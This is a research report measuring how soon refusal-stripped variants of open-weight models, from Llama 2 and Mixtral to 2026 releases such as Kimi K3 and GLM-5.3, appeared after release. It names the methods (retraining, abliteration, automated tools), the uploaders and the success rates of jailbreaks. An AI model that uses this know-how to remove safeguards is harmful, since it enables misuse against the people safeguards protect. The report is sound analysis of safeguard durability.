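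Llama 2 was released on 18 July 2023, according to its licence as reproduced by Ollama. The earliest variant found came out the next day, according to Featherless' *Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored* (2023), and the producer's Hugging Face page lists an "uncensored" Llama 2 dataset last updated on that date. Featherless doesn't specify whether the producer started from the base or the chat model, so it is unclear what the one-day lag measures. The variant that became widely used followed on 20 July, according to Featherless' *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored* (2023). Despite "chat" in its name, its Hugging Face description lists the base model as its parent. Ollama was promoting it by 1 August, within its first 30 days, and later showed 2.6 million combined downloads for this model and a 70-billion-parameter version. Two days is a good estimate of the lag to a widely used variant. The main doubt is that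 Featherless may have used Hugging Face's repository creation dates, which can be earlier than the release of the weights.

The uncensored variant of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took longer to appear than the 7B one. Its maker spent about a week training it, according to Featherless' *llama2_70b_chat_uncensored*, so it can't have appeared much before 25 July, though someone else may have published another 70B variant sooner. Training time seems to have set much of the lag at both sizes. The 7B model came out on 18 July and its variant on 20 July, so the lag was between 24 and 72 hours, and training took about 19 of them. Uploaders could not have become much faster with small models without training for less time or not at all. Qwen3.8-27B's one-day lag in 2026 is only a day shorter than the 7B model's, though Qwen3.8-27B is almost four times the size.

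Mistral AI released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B on 8 December 2023, with so little explanation that Hartford, in *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, called it "a grand puzzle". Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, split into sub-networks, only a few of which run for each piece of text. Hartford began training a variant the next day but had to restart twice, first when the training software added support for the new design and again when Mistral AI published its official version on the Hugging Face Hub on 11 December. Hugging Face's *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b* (2023) shows the first commit and the model upload on 14 December. The lag was six days from the first public weights, or three from the official Hub version. Six is the better figure, since Hartford was already working with the weights on 9 December. Hartford spent part of that time waiting for software support, a delay that would not recur for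 the next model of the same design.

Hugging Face's *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b-GGUF* (2023) shows that TheBloke uploaded a compressed copy of Hartford's variant on the same day, so redistribution was already fast. Ollama's *dolphin-mixtral:8x7b-v2.5-q4_K_S* later showed about 769,000 downloads, but that total covers a family of variants, including some of a larger Mixtral model. Hartford's variant was very likely widely used, though this isn't proven for its first 30 days. It is also a tuned base model, and it doesn't always comply. When a reader reported a refusal, Hartford replied that the training data contained no refusals but that the base model still had opinions. A base model with no refusal training can evidently still refuse, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many refusals.

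### Abliteration in spring 2024

Abliteration only works on a model that refuses, normally the developer's instruct model, so the lag before an abliterated variant appears measures how long the model's refusal training held up after release. The method also avoids the training run that took up much of the lag in 2023, which is why *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes it as a cheaper alternative to retraining. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, removing refusals still required some knowledge of a model's internals until a tool automated the work in late 2025.

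The change of method is separate from the change of starting point, because retraining can strip refusals from an instruct model just as abliteration can. Test results in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* suggest that retraining instruct models this way was common. The study gave 55 harmful prompts to 12 retrained variants, 12 abliterated variants and their parent models. The parents of the retrained variants answered only 21% of the prompts. If most of those parents had been base models without refusal training, the figure would probably have been much higher. Classifying a variant's lag therefore requires checking its parent, not only its label or method.

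People also kept retraining models after abliteration was introduced. By July 2025, the same study had identified 1,620 variants made by training and 548 made by abliteration. These totals include models made before abliteration existed, so they understate its share of uploads from 2024 onwards.

Suppose an instruct model from late 2024 had an abliterated variant after two days, the same lag as Llama 2 7B. A chart of the two lags would show no change, although only the later variant involved removing a developer's safeguard. A fair comparison needs two series, one for the first usable refusal-free chat model of any origin and another for the first instruct model with its refusals removed. The dated 2023 releases belong only in the first series, except possibly the Llama 2 variant of 19 July.

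### The 2024 releases

The large surveys of variants group them mainly by model family or architecture. They can show that people altered a family heavily, but not when the first variant of a particular release appeared. The lag for the 2024 releases therefore can't be calculated, because the date of the first variant is missing.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the same spring that abliteration appeared, so uploaders could soon use either abliteration or fine-tuning to remove refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* names Llama 3 variants made with each method but doesn't date them. One is a version of Dolphin, the series that includes Hartford's Mixtral variant. The study found this version running under another name in a role-play app with more than 14,000 active users, so it may be widely used. The study's main example of abliteration is Daredevil-8B-abliterated.

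Even if the retrained and edited variants of Llama 3 had appeared on the same day, their lags would have had different causes. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken about a day, judging by the Llama 2 variant of similar size. Editing was quicker and needed less computing, but it may have had to wait until someone published the method and wrote usable software, so the edited variant could have come second. That delay would have happened only once, because the method was already in circulation by the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in July.

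*Consiglieres in the Shadow* compares the methods across all the models it tested, not on Llama 3 alone. Retrained variants answered 78% of harmful prompts, up from 21% for their parent models, and abliterated variants answered 68%, up from 13%. The gains were about 57 and 56 percentage points, a difference far too small to matter with 12 variants in each group. The choice of method probably affected when a Llama 3 variant appeared more than whether it worked. Finding the first one through the study's dataset would also require a manual search, because the study's classifier missed a model with both "Llama-3-8B-instruct" and "uncensored" in its name.

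Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that Gemma models accounted for 4.2% of refusal-free repositories created before March 2025 and 11.9% of those created later. Those figures combine every generation of Gemma, so the earlier share could include variants of the first. The study also mentions variants of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, a size Google introduced with Gemma 2, in data that end on 9 September 2025. The lag for that size was therefore less than about 15 months, which is too loose a limit to help identify a trend.

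Llama 3.1 has two rows because its largest model is about 50 times the size of its smallest. Uploaders favour models of about the smaller size, 8B. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most common size was about 8 billion, accounting for roughly 1,750 of the 8,608 repositories. A lag of a few days for the 8B model would be unsurprising, but this is a guess based on uploaders' habits, not a documented release date.

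At two bytes per parameter, the 405B model's weights occupy about 810 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the 8B model, so few hobbyists could load it. Cost alone may not have stopped a well-equipped team, since Sokhansanj cites one that removed most of the safety training from a 70B model for under $200. Lack of demand could have mattered more, because hardly anyone could have run the result at home. The 8B model's lag may not apply to the 405B model, since Llama 2's lag was two days for the smaller size and at least a week for one ten times larger.

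Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, when people were rapidly shifting towards altering Chinese models. 10a Labs found that Chinese models were the source of 1% of new refusal-free uploads in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. Sokhansanj counted 1,096 variants of "Qwen-2", a group that probably includes Qwen2.5, but a count can't establish which came first. The study's dates are also unreliable for Qwen. It links an early rise in uploads to the release of Qwen2 and Llama 2 in June and July 2023, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* dates even the first Qwen 7B to August 2023. Start dates for individual models should come from the developers' own release records.

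These rows should stay open rather than be marked right-censored, which would imply that a search had found no variant. Variants of Llama 3 exist, but the date of the first is missing, so recording its lag as "more than two years" would be false. It is still unclear whether the 405B model has a variant at all, and if a search found none, its row would become right-censored. The other rows need the first commit with weights for the earliest retrained variant and the earliest abliterated one, along with the parent of each. Until those are found, the series has a gap in the year the method changed.

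## Dated releases from 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, refusal-free variants of two new open-weight models appeared within about a day of the weights' release, and one of those models was far too large to run on an ordinary home computer. Developers had trained both models to refuse, so these lags, unlike most of those from 2023, measure how long refusal training lasted. People altered 2025's models in large numbers, but the date of the first variant is missing for each of that year's main releases, so the 2026 lags can't be compared with those from the year before.

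"Open" again means that the date is unknown. The largest models have a separate table further down.

| Release | Weights public | First upload found | First widely used variant | Class of method | Lag | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled models | 20 January 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Start firm |
| DeepSeek-R1, full model | 20 January 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Start firm; a politically decensored copy from February 2025 doesn't count |
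| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Start firm |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Start firm |
| Qwen3 | 28 or 29 April 2025 | Exists for the 14B model, undated | Open | Abliteration (14B) | Open | Start known to within a day |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Start firm |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 3 April 2026 | Open | Open | 0 to 2 days to first upload | End from one hosting listing, start known to the month |
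| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | Same variant | Open; both methods in use by 16 August | 1 day | Start firm, end from EnGenious |

### The missing dates of 2025

The start dates are the easy half. Commey's release records cover R1 and gpt-oss, and the one-day doubt over Qwen3 comes from time zones.

Qwen3 has at least one refusal-free variant, an abliterated copy of the 14-billion-parameter model, but Featherless' listing *huihui-ai/Qwen3-14B-abliterated* gives no upload date for it. The uploader, huihui-ai, is one of the most productive on the Hub, with 192 original variants in the 10a Labs survey. The listing presents the copy as a proof of concept for a faster kind of abliteration, which suggests that slower versions were already in use. It may not be the first variant of Qwen3, or even huihui-ai's first.

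The evidence for Gemma 3 is only indirect. Gemma's share of refusal-free repositories was higher from March 2025, the month Gemma 3 was released, so the later uploads very probably include many Gemma 3 variants, but the share can't be used to date the first one. There is even less evidence for Llama 4. If someone did find a date for its first variant, comparing the lag with the two days for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 would show little, because even Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released, has 109 billion parameters.

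OpenAI released gpt-oss only as instruct models, so developers couldn't use the main method of 2023, tuning a base model. The first refusal-free variant must therefore have involved removing OpenAI's own refusal training. Gpt-oss would be one of the most useful rows in the table if it had a date for that variant. OpenAI made harmful versions for its own testing, but they don't count as the first variant because it kept them private.

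Existing data could probably fill most of these gaps. Sokhansanj's published records cover the early weeks of all five 2025 releases, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs survey, bases its timelines on each repository's publication date. Someone with either dataset could list each model's variants in date order and check the first few.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the two meanings of "uncensored"

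DeepSeek released R1 as a full model with 671 billion parameters and as a set of distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion. The distilled models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on answers generated by R1. They don't share R1's weights, so a quick variant of one would show nothing about how long the full model's refusals lasted. A hobbyist could also alter the smallest distilled model on a single graphics card, while the full model needs a server. 10a Labs found that producers, huihui-ai in particular, often used DeepSeek models as source material, but its survey gives no date for the first R1 variant of either kind, and both rows are open for now.

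In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the full R1 retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1 1776 is well known as an uncensored model, but the censorship it was meant to remove was political. Removing refusals of harmful requests is a different goal, so R1 1776 does not fill the missing entry for the full model.

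Political censorship and safety refusals are different, though they are easy to confuse because a model may decline both a question about Tiananmen and a request for help with a weapon. A model can lose its political refusals and still decline to help with a weapon. It can also lose every refusal and remain politically slanted. R1, for example, often repeated the official Chinese position on sensitive topics rather than declining to answer. Abliteration suppresses the tendency to refuse, so there is no obvious reason it would correct answers the model already gave.

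Some of the censorship that people encountered in January 2025 came from DeepSeek's app, which filtered answers on political topics, rather than from the model's weights. Anyone who ran the downloaded model avoided that filter without altering anything. A complaint about R1's censorship from that month could therefore refer to the app, the model or both.

"Uncensored" can refer to political retraining or to the removal of safety refusals, and mixing the two would distort the trend. Counting R1 1776 as the first refusal-free variant would give the full R1 a lag of about four weeks. GLM-5.3, another very large Chinese model, had its first known variant about a day after its weights came out in August 2026. Comparing these lags would suggest a steep fall in a year and a half, but the R1 lag would measure a company's political retraining, while the GLM-5.3 lag measures a hobbyist account's removal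 of safety refusals. R1 1776 does show that by early 2025 a well-funded team could retrain a 671-billion-parameter model and publish the result within about a month.

A variant's label doesn't show whether its maker removed refusals in general or only Chinese political censorship. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, gives a "censorship refusal rate" of 2.2% for a variant of a model by the French company Mistral AI. "Censorship" there covers refusals in general and has nothing to do with Chinese politics. The maker's test prompts are a better guide. If they are all about Chinese history and government, the variant belongs in a separate record of political decensoring.

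### The smaller models of 2026

For Gemma 4 31B, the refusal-free variant has a date but the original model has no exact release date, the reverse of the 2025 models. A hosting company's listing dates a variant of this 31-billion-parameter model to 3 April 2026. Google released Gemma 4 in April, so if the listing is right, the weights had been public for at most two days when the variant appeared.

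A gap of 0 to 2 days for Gemma 4 would be as short as any from 2023, but the estimate depends on a single date, which may be when a still-empty repository was created. Confirming it requires Google's own release date and the date of the first commit with weights. Until then, the estimate is reasonable but weakly supported. It also describes only the first upload, because the variant's early download count is missing.

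The upload records described earlier show a lag of one day for Qwen3.8-27B. People applied both methods to it almost at once. One producer had retrained it by 15 August, and the page for *Qwen3.8 27B abliterated* (2026), a separate upload, mentions bug fixes as of 16 August. That variant still refused 6 of the 20 harmful prompts in its maker's own test, which suggests that a first upload may be unfinished.

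Qwen3.8-27B is also a selective choice, because it was a prominent release that the press covered. Qwen lists twelve models with published weights between 16 February and 14 August 2026, from 0.8 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters, each with an exact release date. Dating the first refusal-free variant of each would give a much fairer picture than one well-known case. Because all twelve come from the same developer, differences in lag would also be less likely to reflect how firmly different companies train their models to refuse. Only two of the twelve have been examined here, and they gave opposite results.

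### The largest models

The second of those two is Qwen3.8-2.4T, the downloadable version of Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8-Max. In the table, "none known" means that no public variant was known by 5 December 2026, so the lag is right-censored.

| Model | Parameters | Weights public | First upload found | Class of method | How people can get it | Lag to first upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, September 2025 version | 1.03 trillion | September 2025 | Exists, undated | Abliteration | Download | Open |
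| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 27 July 2026 | By 2 August 2026 | Abliteration | Download | At most 6 days |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 12 August 2026 | None known | None | None | Over 115 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Disputed, under 1 trillion | 28 August 2026 | By 29 August 2026 | Abliteration | Download; another version through a paid service | About 1 day or less |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | By 5 November 2026 | None known | None | None | Over 30 days |

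No model in this table has a variant that is known to have passed 1,000 downloads in its first 30 days. Each lag here ends at the first upload, so it isn't directly comparable with the lag for Qwen3.8-27B.

The oldest trillion-parameter variant found is huihui_ai's *kimi-k2-abliterated* on Ollama, an abliterated copy of the Kimi K2 version that Moonshot AI released in September 2025. Its page shows 689 downloads in total, so it never reached 1,000 in any month on that service. The uploader started from a copy that Unsloth, a maker of software for training and running models, had converted to a different number format, and named that copy as the source. A search for models that declare Moonshot's own repository as their parent would therefore miss this variant. The wait for the converted copy may also explain part of the lag between Moonshot's release and the variant.

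#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a very large release, attracted a lot of interest, but little of it reached the refusal-free variants. With just under seven hours left, Moonshot AI's countdown page showed 1,821 people waiting for the weights. The earliest variant found is Uniboshi's *Kimi K3 Abliterated V1*, a downloadable model with no upload date on its page. A web index included the page by 2 August, six days after the weights were released, so the first upload took at most six days and may have taken one.

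Two more repositories appear to hold variants of K3. In the preceding month, SHS-Lab's *Kimi K3 Abliterated* was downloaded 14 times and 0xpwdz's *Kimi K3 Abliterated* 37 times. Both are probably copies of Uniboshi's. 0xpwdz's description has the name of Uniboshi's model at the top. SHS-Lab calls its release an independent work, but all three pages have the same table of measurements, with figures for five groups of weights that match to the last digit. Separate edits of a model this size would be very unlikely to match so exactly. SHS-Lab and 0xpwdz both list Moonshot's original model as the parent, so an automatic count would show three original variants of K3 when there is probably only one.

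0xpwdz reports that the edit removed more than 98% of the safeguards, but that figure comes from the weights alone. In one group, a measure of the refusal signal fell from 0.980 to 0.0153, a drop of 98.44%. This shows that the edit changed the weights as intended, not that K3 now answers 98% of the harmful requests it used to refuse. SHS-Lab acknowledges that nobody has independently evaluated its variant, and the benchmark scores on its page are Moonshot's results for the unaltered K3. The date in the table is therefore that of a first upload, not of the first variant shown to work.

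Wide use is unlikely, although Uniboshi's own download count is missing and could change that. Few people have the hardware. Commey's model has a useful way of handling this. It treats an actor as having effective access to a capability at the earlier of two times:

effective access = min(T, ℓ)

Here T is the date the actor gets an adequate substitute elsewhere, and ℓ is the delay between the release of the weights and the actor being able to use them. For a hobbyist, ℓ for K3 could be years. But a refusal-free variant of Qwen3.8-27B was available 19 days after K3's weights were released. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the unaltered Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general ability index, against 60 for K3, and could run on a consumer machine. For tasks where that level of ability is good enough, the hobbyist gained access to a refusal-free model of this generation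 in August 2026, and the K3 variant made no difference to that access.

#### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the shortest lag of any very large model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. The weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the interval as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

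A refusal-free variant of GLM-5.3 appeared one day after the model's release. The uploader dealignai (2026) edited the weights directly and published the result in compressed form, on a page marked as updated on 29 August. The uploader wrote that date, so it is weaker evidence than a commit history, but it is plausible. A separate company launched its own altered GLM-5.3 on 31 August, so at least two parties had apparently removed the model's refusals within three days.

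Sources disagree on the model's size. dealignai, who worked with the files, gives 753 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. Both figures are well below K3's. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes, which is a lot for a home computer but about a seventh of the 1.56 terabytes that K3's weights occupy.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for tighter safeguards, so their description of GLM-5.3's safeguards as lax isn't neutral. But if their measurements are even roughly right, attackers didn't need to wait for a refusal-free variant. The one-day lag for GLM-5.3 would then be the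 time it took to remove weak safeguards, which isn't evidence that stronger ones could be removed as quickly.

The dates also allow a rough comparison between two ways of delaying misuse. Withholding the weights delayed the first public refusal-free variant by 14 days, and refusal training delayed it by about one more day after the weights were released.

#### Qwen3.8-2.4T

Alibaba's largest model is the main exception to the short lags of August 2026. No refusal-free variant of it was known 115 days after Alibaba released the weights.

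The hosted Qwen3.8-Max came earlier, on 2 August according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and 3 August according to DataNorth. The interval should not be measured from either date, partly because outsiders never received the full model. The hosted version accepts images, video and up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, while the downloadable version accepts only text and has a shorter limit. Anyone wanting a refusal-free Qwen3.8 also had a much easier option two days later in the 27B version, which does accept images. The absence of a known Max variant could therefore reflect low demand as much as any difficulty in making one.

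### Downloads and paid services

Abliteration AI, a startup named after the method, launched the altered GLM-5.3 on 31 August. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. The company still blocks some material, including text that sexualises children or concerns self-harm, so "refusal-free" is again only approximate. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that customers can't download the weights. The company runs the model on its own machines and charges for access.

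By the definition used so far, this launch doesn't end a lag, because nobody outside the company receives a copy. But that definition leaves out hosted access, which is important for very large models. Hardly anyone can run K3's variant, even though it is free to download, while any customer Abliteration AI accepts can use its version of GLM-5.3 from a laptop. That version could have thousands of users, and a count of Hub downloads would miss them.

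Recording the date of first paid access separately would solve this. For GLM-5.3, that date is 31 August, three days after the weights were released. For K3, it is undetermined, since SHS-Lab offers no hosted service and none is known for the other two uploads. The two dates should stay separate because a paid service, unlike a downloaded file, can still be shut down.

Paid services and free downloads can also help each other spread. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that Venice.ai commissioned a refusal-free version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from Hartford, the maker of the Dolphin series. Redistributors then produced 73 repackaged copies, and 77 projects on GitHub use either that model or Venice's paid service. Venice also sells access to an altered version of GLM-4.7 Flash, an earlier and smaller model from Z.ai. Abliteration AI has not made its version of GLM-5.3 available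 for download, so it hasn't led to similar copies, but the free variant from dealignai could.

### Releases with no known variant

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish the weights later. The weights were on Hugging Face by the morning of 5 November, the day TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). No refusal-free variant was known as of 5 December, so the lag is at least 30 days.

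That is too soon to conclude much, because a variant uploaded on 10 November would not yet have had its 30 days to gain users. Moonshot may also have weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skill itself, rather than training the model to refuse more requests. If so, removing the refusals wouldn't restore the skill, and a variant would be less useful to an attacker however quickly it appeared.

Amazon's Ergo, another recent open-weight model, also has no known refusal-free variant. Its release date is too uncertain to calculate even a minimum lag, so it isn't in the table.

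Of the four very large models released since July 2026, K3 had a refusal-free variant within six days and GLM-5.3 had one after about a day. The two right-censored cases, Qwen3.8-2.4T and K3.1 Pro, had no known variant 30 days after release. Leaving them out would give an average lag of at most three and a half days and make removal look nearly instant at any size. Neither that average nor the 30-day result is very secure, because a single upload that the search missed could turn either censored case into a short lag.

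### Advance notice

For the short lags of summer 2026, uploaders also knew in advance that the weights were coming. Moonshot gave 11 days' notice of K3's weights, and Alibaba gave the same notice for Qwen3.8-27B. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing it. In 2023, by contrast, Meta announced Llama 2 on the day it published the weights, and Mistral AI released Mixtral with almost no explanation.

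Uploaders still had to wait for the weights before editing them, but they could do much of the other work earlier, such as renting machines, setting up a page and practising on the previous model in the series. K3's countdown page announced a new architecture, so maintainers of the editing software knew to expect changes. If Mixtral had been announced two weeks ahead, some of Hartford's wait for software support might have fallen before the release.

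The first variants appeared 12 days after the announcement of Qwen3.8-27B, about 15 days after that of GLM-5.3 and up to 17 days after that of K3, all longer than the two days for Llama 2 7B. These figures are a poor measure of how long a safeguard lasts, but they are a reason not to treat a one-day lag in 2026 as one day's work. Advance notice can't fully explain the short lags, though, because uploaders had more than a week's warning of Qwen3.8-2.4T and up to 12 days' warning of K3.1 Pro, and neither has a known variant.

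## Whether the dated releases and aggregate trackers show a decline

The dated releases don't establish that the lag has shrunk since 2023. The median lag for widely used variants is four days in 2023 and one day in 2026, but the first figure is based on only two releases and the second on one. With most other counting methods, the difference is smaller or too uncertain to confirm. A measure covering hundreds of releases would be better evidence. One catalogue is presented as having such a measure, but its public description includes no results.

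### Aggregate trackers

The catalogue abliteration.org, run by a company in Estonia, lists more than 15,000 altered models from over 3,600 accounts. The operator says it tracks "reaction time to new base models", where "base model" seems to mean any model that somebody altered, including instruct models. The description of the catalogue gives no reaction times and doesn't explain how the operator calculates them, so for now the measure can't show whether the gap has shrunk.

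Any figures would need checking before they could show a trend, starting with which two dates the tracker's operator measures between. An average that covered only models that already have a refusal-free variant would also leave out the slowest cases.

How the catalogue dates old entries matters most. It timestamps when each file "entered the market". If that is the day the catalogue first listed the file, variants older than the catalogue would appear to have been released later than they were, and lags would seem to fall as soon as tracking began. The test dates on the leaderboard that Puri used had a similar fault, because the leaderboard started in mid-2023 and tested older models late.

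The published surveys count variants over time but don't measure how long each original model went without one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* comes closest, with a chart of new variants per month. The count jumps after some major releases in 2023, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that groups were already set up to adapt new models quickly. That may be right, but a monthly count can't distinguish a two-day lag from a twenty-day one, and a jump may consist mostly of variants that came after a model's first.

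NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. This growth does not show that the first variant of each model arrived sooner, because the total could also have risen tenfold if many more variants followed the first.

### "A few days" and "inside a week"

People who follow these models tend to describe the lag in days. EnGenious writes that someone publishes an abliterated version "usually inside a week". *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that people have stripped safeguards from large open-weight systems "within days of release". Users in online discussions also mention a few days.

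These estimates fit the dated releases of 2026 well, but they also fit those of 2023. Llama 2 7B had a popular variant after two days and Mixtral had one after six, so "usually inside a week" would have been just as reasonable an estimate in December 2023. Showing a decline would require a comparable estimate from an earlier year, and none of these estimates comes with one.

The estimates also leave out how many releases had no refusal-free variant. EnGenious documents a single fast case. *Guardrails Under Test* says that removing refusals gets harder as models get larger, and that it is an open question whether the newest frontier models resist removal. That assessment may already be out of date, since a variant of Kimi K3 was online within six days of the weights' release.

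NPR reports that removing guardrails "used to take time and deep expertise", whereas an automated tool can now do it in as little as a few minutes. But processing the model is only part of the lag. The uploader also has to notice the release, wait for software that supports it, check the result and upload it. For the popular Llama 2 7B variant, between 5 and 53 hours of the lag would have remained even if training had been instant.

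### Medians for 2023 and 2026

No release from 2024 or 2025 has a dated lag, so only 2023 and 2026 can be compared. Several of the lags in those years are ranges, so the medians are ranges too. For the low figure in the table below, every uncertain lag is set to one day. For the high figure, each is set to its upper limit: 15 days for Vicuna-13B, 34 for WizardLM-7B (if its weights came out on 1 April), two for Gemma 4 31B and six for Kimi K3.

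The one day given earlier for GLM-5.3 should be widened to a range of one to four days. Cornelißen, who checked the model's page on 2 September, dates the weights to 25 August, three days before the date used so far and four days before the variant of 29 August. If that date is right, the wait for the paid version reported by 商傳媒 would double from three days to six.

| Lags compared | 2023 median (releases) | 2026 median (releases) |
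|---|---|---|
| First widely used variant | 4 days (2) | 1 day (1) |
| First upload, where one is known | 1 to 10.5 days (4) | 1 to 3 days (4) |
| First upload, including releases with no known variant | 1 to 10.5 days (4) | 1 to 5 days (6) |
| First upload, stripped instruct models only | None firmly dated | 1 to 6 days (5) |
| First upload, models of 27 to 47 billion parameters | 6 days (1) | 1 to 1.5 days (2) |

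The apparent fall of three-quarters in the first row is very weak evidence of a decline. It rests on only three lags, so the one from 2026 would be the shortest by chance one time in three. The row also omits the four very large models of 2026, because none is known to have a widely used variant. If none of them has one, most of the year's releases still lack such a variant and the 2026 median cannot yet be calculated.

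The 2023 and 2026 ranges for first uploads overlap almost completely. The high end for 2023 comes from Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-7B, whose weights have unclear release dates. The 2023 median would be eight days, higher than any plausible figure for 2026, if both variants took about ten days, but there would be no change if both took one day. Finding those two release dates would improve this comparison more than adding another famous release from 2026.

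There is no firm 2023 baseline for instruct models with their refusals removed. The only possible case is the Llama 2 variant of 19 July, which appeared one day after the model's release, so including it would not show a decline.

Comparing models of similar size gives the best hint of a decline. Mixtral, with about 47 billion parameters in total, had its first refusal-free variant after six days, while Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B had theirs after at most two. But Mixtral is the only 2023 model in this comparison, and it is an awkward case because its variant was a tuned base model and its lag halves if counted from the official Hub version. Models of around 8 billion parameters, which uploaders favour, would allow a better comparison, but no 2026 release of that size has a dated variant.

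### Releases that are still waiting

Two of the six releases from 2026 have no known variant, and leaving them out lowers the top of the range from five days to three. This effect, called right-censoring, can make the times appear to decline when they have not, as a small invented data set shows. Suppose that five models came out recently and that their first variants will arrive after the times in the second column.

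| Invented release | True lag | Days since release | Lag recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 15 | 2 days |
| B | 4 days | 60 | 4 days |
| C | 10 days | 100 | 10 days |
| D | 40 days | 30 | More than 30 days |
| E | 90 days | 20 | More than 20 days |

Now suppose that five models from 2023 had the same true lags. All their variants have appeared by now, so their median is ten days. If a researcher drops D and E from the recent group because they have no variant yet, the recent median is four days. The lag then seems to have fallen by 60%, although the true lags are the same. Keeping D and E as "more than 30" and "more than 20" days makes C the middle value again and gives the correct median of ten.

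Sorting works here because D and E have already waited longer than ten days. It fails for a sixth model, F, that came out three days ago and has no variant, since F might end up on either side of the middle. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients join a trial at different times, and they commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

share still waiting after day t = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every day i up to t

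Here dᵢ is the number of models that get their first variant on day i, and nᵢ is the number still waiting and under observation just before it. On day 2, one of six models gets a variant, so the share without one falls to 5/6. F then drops out of the calculation because it has been observed for only three days. On day 4, one of the remaining four gets a variant, and the share falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5%. On day 10, one of the remaining three gets a variant, and the share falls to about 42%. This is the first time it drops below half, so the median is still ten days.

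The estimator is based on the assumption that refusal-free variants of models observed only briefly would take about as long to appear as those of the other models. That may not hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is recent and unusually large.

A cruder measure, which needs no estimator, is the share of releases at least a week old that had a variant within a week. For 2026 it is four of six (67%). For 2023 it is at least two of five and possibly all five (40% to 100%), because the dates for Vicuna-13B, WizardLM-7B and Llama 2 70B are too imprecise to show whether their variants appeared within a week. The 2026 share falls within the 2023 range, so this measure shows no clear change either.

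### Choosing releases before looking for variants

OLMo-2-32B, the only model in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* without a third-party abliteration, is missing from the dated releases above because of how such releases are chosen. People often call a release major because it attracted many derivatives, so a list of major releases tends to favour models that somebody altered quickly.

This selection probably isn't equally strong every year. If it were, it would make all the lags look short without creating a trend. EnGenious wrote about Qwen3.8-27B because its refusals disappeared so fast, which helped put the model on the list. The 2023 cases are known mainly because their variants, such as Hartford's, stayed popular. Choosing 2026 cases for speed and 2023 cases for popularity would exaggerate any decline.

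The remedy is to choose the releases before searching for variants, using a rule that ignores whether variants exist. For example, the list could include every instruct model within set size ranges that a few named developers published in each year. The researcher would then search for variants of every model on the list and also record the models for which the search found none. The twelve Qwen releases of 2026 would be a good start.

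A list of this kind could have few gaps. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* chose its models to compare newer releases with their predecessors, and all but OLMo-2-32B had a third-party variant. The models included Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-7B, so variants exist for two of the 2024 families that still lack dates. Filling in those dates requires finding the earliest upload for each family.

A fairly short list would be enough to detect a large change. With three releases from each year, every 2026 lag would be shorter than every 2023 lag by luck only one time in 20. With four from each year, the chance is one in 70. Real lags would probably overlap, so more cases would be needed, but a dozen from each year would be far more informative than the present handful.

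### How far a short lag can fall

Even on a better list, a lag can't fall below zero when the uploader has to start from the released weights. A four-day drop is 80% of a five-day lag but only 4% of a 90-day lag, so percentages may exaggerate the importance of changes among short lags. On the earlier estimate based on Commey's model, lags of five days and one day both preserve less than 1% of a safeguard's deterrent value.

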